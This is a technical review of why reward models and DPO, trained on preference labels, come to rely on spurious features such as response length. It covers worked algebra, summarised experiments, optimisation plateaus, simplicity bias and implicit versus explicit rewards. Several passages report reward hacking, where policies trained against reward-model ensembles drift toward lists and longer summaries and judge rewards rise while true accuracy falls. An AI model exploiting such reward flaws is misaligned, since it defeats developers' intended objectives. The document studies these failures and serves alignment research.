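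2 θ_c + 0.5 θ_s = 0.4 and 0.5 θ_c + θ_s = 0.2,

and the weights are 0.171 for quality and 0.114 for length. Given the noisy reading and the length, the best guess of the true quality difference is 0.43 times the reading plus 0.29 times the length difference. The learned weights are 0.4 times these numbers. Length improves the guess, so a model that maximises likelihood uses it, although no rater cares about length.

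The table shows how the result depends on the noise. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, assuming unlimited training data and normally distributed differences.

| Variance of the error in quality | Weights (quality, length) | Accuracy, correlation kept | Accuracy, correlation reversed | Accuracy if the model ignored length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.400, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
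| 0.1 | (0.353, 0.024) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | (0.171, 0.114) | 77% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | (0.063, 0.168) | 71% | 47% | 65% |

At a variance of 1, using length raises accuracy by two points when the correlation holds and lowers it by eight when the correlation reverses. At a variance of 4, the model does worse than chance after the reversal. In both cases, using length would improve accuracy on a held-out test with the same correlation as the training data.

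White's paper also proposes tests for misspecification, but they would detect almost none here because, given the noisy reading and the length, the labels very nearly follow a logistic function with the learned weights.

A spurious feature gains weight when it helps predict the label beyond what the model extracts from the intended features, as it does in both failures. This can be checked using the errors of the best model that uses only the intended features, where an error is the label minus the predicted probability. If the spurious feature is correlated with these errors, some nonzero weight on it fits better than zero; otherwise, its best-fitting weight is zero. This is true of the exact logistic loss as well as the approximation, because the loss is convex.

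The condition also explains what happens when raters never make mistakes. The likelihood then keeps rising as the quality weight grows, so no finite weight is best, and developers have to limit the weights. Suppose that quality and length differences are again +1 or −1 and that the quality weight cannot exceed 4. The best length weight is then 0.56. The better response is longer in three quarters of the pairs, and a positive length weight widens the score gap in those pairs and narrows it in the rest. Up to 0.56, the widening reduces the loss by more than the narrowing increases it. So perfect labels can leave weight on a spurious feature if the model's weights are capped. The model still ranks these responses correctly, however, because the quality weight is much larger than the length weight.

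### What more data can reduce

Theorem 5.3 of Moya and colleagues separates the error that shrinks with more data from the error that does not. Let J(θ) be the expected log-likelihood on the pairs a model meets after training. Call the weights that maximise J the best deployment weights, θ_Q. Let θ_train be the best-fitting weights for the training distribution, and let θ̂ be the weights learned from n training pairs. The shortfall of the learned weights is

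J(θ_Q) − J(θ̂) = [J(θ_Q) − J(θ_train)] + [J(θ_train) − J(θ̂)].

The difference between J(θ_Q) and J(θ_train) is the shift term. It does not depend on n. The rest is the estimation term, and the theorem bounds it with a quantity that shrinks as n grows:

Γ = 2β √(2(d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ.

In this formula, d is the number of features, 1 − δ is the confidence level, B is a limit on the size of the weights and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with 10 features, 95% confidence and β = 1, the part that depends on n falls from 0.72 at 200 pairs to 0.05 at 50,000, while the penalty's part stays at 0.01. The theorem assumes small score gaps and requires that deployment pairs don't vary much in directions where the training pairs hardly vary.

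The shift term in the theorem can be zero. This happens if raters judge by quality alone and the model has an exact measure of quality, because the intended weights are then best under any correlation below 1. In that case, enough data will remove the whole shortfall.

With an error variance of 1 in the quality reading, reversing the correlation leaves a shift term of 0.0065, which is the difference between the training weights' loss of 0.6882 and the best deployment weights' loss of 0.6817. The best deployment weights are 0.171 for quality and −0.114 for length, so they penalise long answers. The theorem's benchmark is the best predictor of the new labels, which uses the reversed correlation just as the trained model used the original one. A model that ignored length would have a loss of 0.6831 under both correlations. Developers who want length to have no effect would prefer this model,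 although it is not the best predictor on either set of data.

### Which case do the experiments test?

Moya and colleagues ran several experiments with ordinary preference pairs. Whether these experiments support the claim about correct labels depends on how they generated the labels and the spurious features.

| Experiment | What determines the labels | Why spurious features could keep weight with unlimited data |
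|---|---|---|
| Linear model, feature differences drawn directly | In effect, all features | The labels depend on them |
| Linear model, raters who use all features | All features | The labels depend on them |
| Linear model, raters who use intended features | Intended features only | No reason |
| Linear model, reversed correlation | Intended features only, according to the listed settings | No reason in those settings |
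| Five items with linear rewards | Intended features only | The spurious feature always changes together with an intended one |
| Small neural network | A hidden quality variable | They appear to measure quality more precisely |
| Llama choosing hotels | True utility, without errors | They reveal utility more directly |

In the experiment with feature differences drawn directly, the researchers did not simulate raters. They drew each difference between the preferred and the rejected response from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix C, but this still implies a model of the raters. For a pair whose features differ by Δ, the odds that the first response won are the density at Δ divided by the density at −Δ. That ratio is exp(2μᵀC⁻¹Δ), which describes Bradley–Terry raters with weights 2C⁻¹μ. Those weights include the spurious features unless someone chooses μ and C to prevent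 it. The trained model approached these weights, which confirms the algebra, but the experiment's implied raters do care about the spurious features.

The version with explicit raters who use all features is similar. Its features are independent, so correlation leakage cannot occur, and the spurious weights accurately estimate what the simulated raters value. The score gaps in this experiment were too large for the simple equation, so it predicted spurious weights that were too small. Moya and colleagues replaced the factor of ¼ in the approximation with the average slope of the logistic function over the actual gaps, and the corrected prediction matched.

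The relevant simulation is the one in which raters use only intended features. Quality and spurious features were correlated, and the researchers trained the model on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds. The spurious weights rose above the predicted level, then drifted down but remained above it at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score gaps that had grown too large for the approximation. One would also expect a rise and then a decline if the weights were returning towards zero. Even then, they would not reach exactly zero, because 10,000 noisy labels leave some estimation error.

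Another linear simulation, by Moya and colleagues, is harder to interpret. They trained on between 200 and 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.75, then tested with the sign of the spurious features flipped. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on the original distribution but levelled off just below chance after the flip. According to the listed settings, however, the labels depended only on intended features, which the linear model had access to. Unlimited data should therefore drive the spurious weights to zero, so that the flip has no effect. The simulation limited the size of the weights, which can shift some weight to correlated features, but accuracy below chance requires the spurious features to outweigh the intended ones. Something beyond the listed settings probably explains the result, so it is weak evidence that models trained on correct labels keep weight on spurious features.

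The experiment with five items used three kinds of comparison. The spurious feature differed in only one kind, and one intended feature differed there by the same amount. The labels therefore determine only the sum of the two features' weights, which is 0.1. Training that starts with both weights at zero changes them equally, so each ends at about 0.05. The two features are perfectly correlated, as in the previous section, so more data of the same kind cannot remove the weight on the spurious feature.

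### A small network with a precise shortcut

The small network shows most clearly that reliance on spurious features can persist as the data grow. Moya and colleagues gave each item a hidden quality and derived its label from that quality. They generated both intended and spurious features from the same quality, then mixed all the features together with a fixed random network. The model being trained received only this mixture as input, so it could not read off the intended features directly.

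Accuracy was about 25% when the spurious correlations were reversed at test time, and it stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In a related test, the model was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with true quality than on pairs where they disagreed.

This result is unsurprising given how the features were built. The ten intended features appear to equal quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so their average has noise of about 0.32. One spurious feature, the shortcut, has noise of 0.15. If its listed strength of 6 multiplies quality, that noise is 0.025 on the scale of quality. The other ten spurious features also seem less noisy than the intended ones, since each is 0.9 times quality plus noise of about 0.44.

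An ideal predictor with this information would also give most of its weight to the spurious features and fall far below chance when they reversed. The network's flat curve is therefore good evidence that correct labels do not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature when that feature measures quality better than the intended features do. Additional pairs cannot remove the noise, because it is in the inputs. However, the experiment doesn't test a spurious feature that adds no information beyond the intended ones, which is the case that "generically" excludes.

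### A language model choosing hotels

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two hotels for a traveller. A formula computed each hotel's true utility from its price, distance, star rating and amenities, some of which mattered only to certain travellers. The label always went to the hotel with the higher utility, so the data contained no labelling errors.

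The descriptions also included seven spurious attributes, among them the building's age, the size of the lobby, the number of employees and the street number. In training, better hotels had better values of all seven, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The researchers trained the model with DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 pairs for each condition. Accuracy was 92% with the correlation kept, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed.

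The drop to 74% shows that the spurious attributes still affected the model's choices when they no longer carried any information about utility, in effect adding noise to its scores. With the correlation reversed, the model still chose correctly more than half the time, so it must also have learned a good deal about the intended attributes.

To use those attributes, the model had to combine several numbers and take the traveller's needs into account, whereas any one of the spurious attributes indicated utility almost directly. The experiment therefore resembles the case of noisy quality, except that the noise comes from the model's own imperfect calculation. The short training run may also have contributed by ending before the model reached its best-fitting weights.

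This difference affects whether more data would help. The hotel descriptions state the intended attributes exactly, so a model with more examples might learn to compute utility more accurately and rely less on the lobby and the street number. Moya and colleagues conclude that more data alone does not remove reliance on spurious attributes in language models either. But when they trained Llama without tie training, they used only sets of 5,000 pairs, so the hotel experiment does not show how Llama's reliance changes with the amount of data.

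## Can training stop at the wrong solution, and would the best-scoring one be right?

Training can stop at the wrong solution, and the best-scoring solution can also be wrong. A longer run or a better optimiser might help if training stopped short of the best score, but it only brings the model closer to a wrong solution if the best-scoring one is wrong.

The table groups the cases by whether training reached the global optimum (the lowest loss the model can achieve) and whether it found the intended weights. The examples use the quality and length weights from earlier sections.

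| | Intended weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss reached | (0.4, 0), when raters judge by quality and the model sees quality exactly | (0.171, 0.114), when the model's reading of quality has an error variance of 1 |
| Lower loss available | (0.4, 0), when raters value only quality but overlook some merits of short answers | (0, 0.2), when training stops before the model learns about quality |

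For the raters who overlook short answers, the intended weights have a loss of 0.6784, but weights of (0.3, 0.1) have a lower loss, 0.6772. A model that reached the intended weights would move away from them if training continued.

### What a gap in the score reveals

A run that stops at a local optimum has a higher loss than the same model could reach on the same data. Competing rewards have exactly the same loss when the data cannot identify the reward. With a misspecified model, the solution that developers would prefer can even have a higher loss, as in the example with noisy readings of quality, where ignoring length raises the loss.

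Developers can test whether training missed a better-scoring solution by training the same model again from other starting points, including weights they believe are close to the intended ones. If any run reaches a clearly lower loss on the same data, the original run missed a better solution, but one may still exist even if no run finds it. The runs also have to use the same architecture, because a larger network may score better simply because it can represent more functions.

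Local optima cannot explain a spurious weight when the reward is linear in its features. The logistic loss on each pair is convex in the score gap, and the gap is linear in the weights, so the total loss is convex. Any point where its gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum. This also applies to the DPO policies that Moya and colleagues analyse. If such a model relies on length after full training with plenty of data, the cause must be in the labels, the features or a limit on the weights.

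### A plateau that looks like the end of training

A small change to the running example makes the loss non-convex. Suppose the quality weight is a product u·v, as if the information about quality had to pass through two layers of a network, while length has a single weight w. The score gap is then

u · v · Δc + w · Δs.

This model can represent the same rewards as before, so its lowest possible loss is still 0.6735. But the gradient for u is now proportional to v, and vice versa, so if both are zero, neither changes. The length weight then settles at 0.2, the best value for a model that ignores quality. All three gradients are zero there, and the loss is 0.6883.

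To see whether this point is a local optimum, we can change u and v slightly. The loss nearby is approximately

0.6883 − 0.074 · u · v.

The loss falls if u and v have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. A point like this, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, is a saddle point.

Training can still stay near the wrong solution for hundreds of steps. With u and v both starting at 0.01, w starting at zero, unlimited data and a learning rate of 0.1, the length weight reaches 0.18 after 100 steps. Over the next 200 steps, the loss falls by less than 0.001. The model prefers the longer response in every pair until about step 500, when the quality weight overtakes the length weight. By step 1,000, both weights are within 0.01 of their intended values. Starting u and v at 0.001 instead would add about 310 steps to the plateau.

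A developer who stops training when 100 steps improve the loss by less than 0.001 would stop on this plateau, with a model that relies on length. Moya and colleagues call the early movement towards features that are more common in preferred responses "early-training drift", and note that later training could reverse it. Later training does reverse it here, but only if the developer continues past the plateau.

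Similar plateaus occur in larger models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes finding the principal components of a dataset as a problem with one global minimum and a series of saddle points with successively lower loss. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks that learn whether an even or odd number of selected bits are on. They learn this abruptly, after a long period in which the useful signal grows but the loss curve doesn't show it.

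### Local optima that more data cannot remove

Some models get stuck permanently at a wrong solution during training. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied models that explain data as coming from several hidden groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre. It assumed equally large groups, a correct model and unlimited data, so the true centres have the highest likelihood.

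Suppose three groups have true centres at 0, 10 and 100, each with a variance of 1. A model might put one centre at 5 and two at 100. The centre at 5 is the average of the points around it, so moving it slightly makes the fit worse, as does moving either of the others. But the log-likelihood is about 8 lower per observation than with the true centres. Moving the first two groups further apart would widen the gap, and Jin and colleagues prove that such gaps can be arbitrarily large.

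They also analysed expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting these models, when it starts from randomly chosen data points. With M groups, it ends at a bad solution with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a positive constant. The number of restarts needed to find a good solution therefore grows exponentially with the number of groups. In models like these, a developer could compare many random restarts, find no gap between their scores and still have missed the best solution.

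### Why training often finds the simple feature first

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. In one of their datasets, every feature predicted the class perfectly. The simplest feature needed only one piece, a single threshold, while each of the others needed four because the classes alternated across five bands.

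To find out which features a trained network used, the team shuffled some features across examples so those features no longer carried information about the class. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had almost no effect.

The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the others. With the team's default noise setting, a threshold on that feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each banded feature could reach 100%. Networks that used only the simple feature were therefore less accurate than they could have been, even on data like their training data. When all the features predict perfectly, using only the simple one doesn't lower accuracy on such data.

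Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars or trucks, and found that networks relied only on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task with a spectral analysis of the networks. It treats the top-ranked components as the most important features and finds that networks do pick up information from the photographs. The two results may be compatible, because a network can contain information that has little effect on its predictions.

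Newer theory describes when a shortcut keeps a network from learning a complex feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) trained a two-layer network to detect whether two bits differ, when a third bit usually matched the right answer. The network learned the third bit first, and its growing weight on that bit suppressed learning of the other two.

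LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy on those exceptions approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. They also report preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of examples are exceptions, the network eventually learns the true rule but still keeps the shortcut.

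The score gap shrinks as exceptions become rarer. If 10% of examples are exceptions, a model that uses only the third bit cannot have a logistic loss below 0.33, while a model that follows the rule can approach zero. With exceptions in 0.1% of examples, the shortcut's loss can be as low as 0.008, a difference from zero that a developer could easily overlook.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple features as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data given the model. They found that neural networks followed the path this trade-off predicts on a partly synthetic benchmark. In the running example, using quality instead of length saves about 0.021 bits per pair. If the quality feature took 1,000 more bits to describe, using it would shorten the total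 description after about 47,000 pairs. On this account, more data can move a model from a shortcut to a complex feature, but only if the complex feature improves predictions.

### How one feature can starve another

The logistic loss also slows the learning of other features once one feature explains the labels. Suppose raters never make mistakes and the better response is always longer. Once length alone puts the preferred response's reward 5 points ahead, the probability the model gives the wrong choice has fallen from 50% to 0.7%. Updates shrink in proportion, so the weight on quality grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The loss is already 0.007, so close to its lower limit of zero that the remaining gap is hard to notice.

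*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a network of 500 hidden units and two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes a straight boundary possible, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer, changing the optimiser and using several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

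Under the paper's formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the model's final response to the second. Its theorem assumes that the network is linear in its parameters and that training penalises large weights. These assumptions make the training objective convex, so the starved solution is the global optimum and a better optimiser would find it too. The paper instead proposes spectral decoupling, which changes the objective to penalise large scores rather than large weights. This keeps the model from fitting the labels so confidently with one feature that little training signal remains for learning the others.

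*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, the networks behind current language models. It argues that syntax dominates the gradient because the loss has higher curvature in directions related to syntax than in those related to meaning. Its analysis approximates the loss with a quadratic function, so it explains why models learn semantic features slowly, but not why a model would never learn them.

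### Equal scores from different mechanisms

When several solutions score equally well, arbitrary details of training can determine which one a developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. In systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that changing only a choice such as the random seed barely changed ordinary test results but did change performance on stress tests, which check specific behaviours that matter in use.

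D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so other well-trained models would probably use them too. Large differences between seeds therefore suggest underspecification. But agreement between seeds doesn't rule it out, because simplicity bias can lead every run to the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles could fail to correct this bias.

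Solutions with different mechanisms can be connected by a path along which the loss stays low. When the better response is always longer, for example, a straight line of equally good weights runs from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.4). In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained one deep image classifier on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the label, and another on pictures without the box. The loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of parameters, but they easily found a curved path where it stayed low.

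The loss is nearly flat along the path between the classifier that relies on the box and the other solution. No barrier of higher loss therefore separates the two, but gradient descent has little slope to follow and can leave the classifier relying on the box. Lubana and colleagues also show that ordinary fine-tuning on pictures without the box can fail to remove this reliance.

### Reward models that agree only on familiar data

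Reward models are underspecified too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

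The models agreed less about which response was best. Two models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses among 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and chat responses. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy's responses. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and they scored each other's top-scoring responses too highly.

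One remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, so that one model's mistake has less influence. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five to choose among sampled summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's models came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% when a single model was used instead of an ensemble.

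Ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against an ensemble of reward models, the share of responses formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses in those data, so the data did not favor lists. Summaries also doubled in length. The reward models had apparently all generalized to unfamiliar responses in the same wrong way.

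Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even 100 are worth less than two.

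Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that every model shares. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate models would give if long answers really were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of whether an answer is correct, or an assumption about the form of the errors.

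*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimising a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on average, and uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. But *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model against the average judgement of four language models from different developers. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems first improved, then declined while the average reward from the four judges kept rising.

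### When a better search finds a worse answer

Machine translation is a clear case where the best-scoring answer is wrong. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and developers usually look for a likely one with beam search, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents an exact search that always finds the most probable output. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is less likely than a complete one it has already found.

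In one test, a standard transformer translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at each step, missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, yet its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, that output was an empty translation.

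Beam search looks through a trained model's outputs, whereas training searches over parameters, but the same distinction applies. The model gave its highest probability to a bad translation, which is a model error. Beam search hid this error by failing to find that translation, a failure Stahlberg and Byrne call a search error.

If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 would score higher. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the most probable output was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words). Other architectures were also affected, although a larger, highly optimised transformer produced empty outputs for only 25.8% of sentences.

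Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because many outputs then clustered just above the minimum length. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought translations to roughly the right length. With this correction, exact search scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search scored without it. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the correction does not fix the underlying error in the model.

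The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that translation quality peaks when beam search keeps ten candidates and falls as it keeps more. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) therefore proposes evaluating translation models with an exact search that also examines other high-scoring outputs, so that search errors cannot hide model errors.

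## Are likelihood-based scores more easily misled by surface cues than separate reward models?

A score computed from a language model's own likelihoods depends more on the exact wording of a response than a separate reward model's score does. In experiments with small models, DPO's implicit reward was usually less accurate than a separate reward model on new or reworded responses, but it did as well or better on subjects absent from training. Raw likelihood can also be high simply because a response's wording is common. Exact search in translation showed that the most probable output can even be empty.

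### Two scores from one language model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways to turn the same language model into a reward model. When the network reads a prompt and a response, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which captures much of their meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

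r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h is the hidden representation and u is the list of weights.

The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. To compute π, the network forms a hidden representation before each token of the response, multiplies it by a separate weight vector for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. An implicit reward and a separate reward model can start from the same network, train on the same preference pairs and minimise the same logistic loss.

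The example of quality and length can't show a difference between likelihood-based scores and separate reward models, because its policy assigns probabilities to whole responses and both designs solve the same regression. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that in models of this kind the two designs have the same best weights and need the same amount of data. The difference appears when the language model has to generate its response one token at a time.

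### How one training step changes an unseen response's score

Suppose we train on one pair, with y⁺ preferred to y⁻, and then score a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄. Razin and colleagues keep the hidden representations fixed and update only the final weights. The explicit model's score for the new response changes by

η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The tokens themselves do not appear in this formula, so the change depends only on the hidden representations.

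For example, suppose the only relevant number in the representation measures agreement. It is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No", 0.9 for "Sure" and −0.9 for "Never". A training step that favours "Yes" over "No" raises the score of "Sure" by 1.8ηg and lowers that of "Never" by the same amount, although neither word was in the training pair.

With the implicit reward, the same step changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" still change, because probabilities must add up to 1, but by the same factor, so the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy never exceeds 50% on pairs of tokens it did not see in training. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

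With longer responses, the step's effect is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in one of the training responses. Each pairing contributes the product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. Let a be the token in the new response and b the token in the preferred response, and let p and q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two places. Then

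ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v)q(v).

The term 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The rejected response's tokens contribute in the same way, but with the opposite sign.

Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 45%, "excellent" 45% and some third word 10% at both places. If the preferred response uses "great", ρ is 0.515 for a new response that also uses "great" but −0.485 for one that uses "excellent". Training on "great" can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase that uses "excellent". Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the others, and more plausible alternatives lose more.

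Under this derivation, explicit reward models can still fit spurious features. If the hidden representation contains information about length, the reward can depend on length through the weights u. Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment used DPO, but an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs could also have put weight on lobby size.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, then trained both kinds of reward model using four small language models. This time they let the hidden representations change during training.

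Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, and means the implicit models almost always scored the paraphrase of the rejected response higher. Negative values of ρ can produce such a reversal.

The larger experiment used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code. In a second round, they trained the models on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics comparisons, and used another mathematics set to test changed wording. The table gives average accuracies.

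| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A differently worded mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

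The mathematics results fit the theory well, because the implicit models fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than chance on the differently worded set. The chat results are less clear. Explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but their accuracy fell about nine points from the original responses, while the implicit models' accuracy fell about four. Razin and colleagues suggest that new chat responses already differ in wording from those seen in training, which would explain why the implicit models were about ten points behind on the original responses.

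After chat training, the implicit models led the explicit ones by ten points on mathematics and code, so explicit models are not more robust in general. The theory gives no reason to expect explicit models to lead when the subject changes, but it doesn't explain why they fall behind, and Razin and colleagues leave this open.

They also tested scoring a response by asking the language model whether it is good and taking the probability of the answer "Yes". Their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for this design. The dependence on wording therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens, since the "Yes" score is also a probability but doesn't have this weakness.

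### Does the implicit reward suffer because it must also generate?

Another explanation for the accuracy gap is that a model with an implicit reward must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them, because raising a response's reward also makes the model more likely to produce it. If correct answers are harder to produce than to check, one might expect this extra requirement to make the score less accurate.

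Razin and colleagues prove that learning to check answers does not require learning to produce them. The implicit reward measures the relative change in an answer's probability, and a large relative change can leave the probability tiny. To score correct answers δ points above incorrect ones, the model need not raise their total probability by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers had a combined probability of one in a trillion before training, the model could rank them perfectly while producing a correct answer less than once in 40 million attempts.

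One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished real cycles from false ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the language model behind the implicit reward produced no correct cycles.

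The accuracy gap also remained when Razin and colleagues removed π_ref from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit reward models on all the tokens' representations rather than just the last one's. These results concern how well the scores rank responses, and Razin and colleagues allow that the difficulty of generation may still help explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

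### When the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO can also learn the wrong reward because the policy is not flexible enough to express the right one. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of every response independently. Gopalan, in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, points out that a reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt, whereas a real language model has only several billion parameters. Changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses.

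*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when a policy cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express. Response pairs that appear more often in the training data count for more in this fit, as they do for any reward model trained on the logistic loss. The frequency of pairs can therefore determine which response the policy learns to favour, although it makes no difference when the policy can express the true reward.

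Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. B is therefore the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C.

Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so training should lower θ. The implicit rewards for A, B and the third response are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant.

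Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, so DPO fits that gap by setting βθ = 1. This also gives B an implicit reward of −1, below both A and C. The data contain hardly any evidence against B, but the policy cannot raise A's implicit reward without lowering B's.

The table shows how the result depends on which comparisons dominate. The last column gives the average true reward when β = 10.

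| Comparisons in the data | Fitted βθ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all A against C | 1 | 1.97 |
| Almost all A against B | −0.5 | 2.02 |
| Almost all B against C | −2 | 2.07 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 2.01 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would choose a βθ of about −0.5. Comparisons of B with C push the policy in the right direction but about four times as far. The average reward is higher, but not by enough to offset the larger KL penalty for moving further from the reference model.

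Every label distribution in this example is correct, and training reaches the lowest possible loss. An explicit reward model with a separate number for each response would recover the true gaps as long as the comparisons connected all three responses. The example doesn't show how often real language models meet such a constraint. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies when β is large enough to keep the policy close to where it started.

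The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each training response. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change which policy RLHF chooses. In the example, AuxDPO can move C's score relative to the other two. It can then match all three true gaps with βθ = −0.5, whatever the mix of comparisons, as long as some include B.

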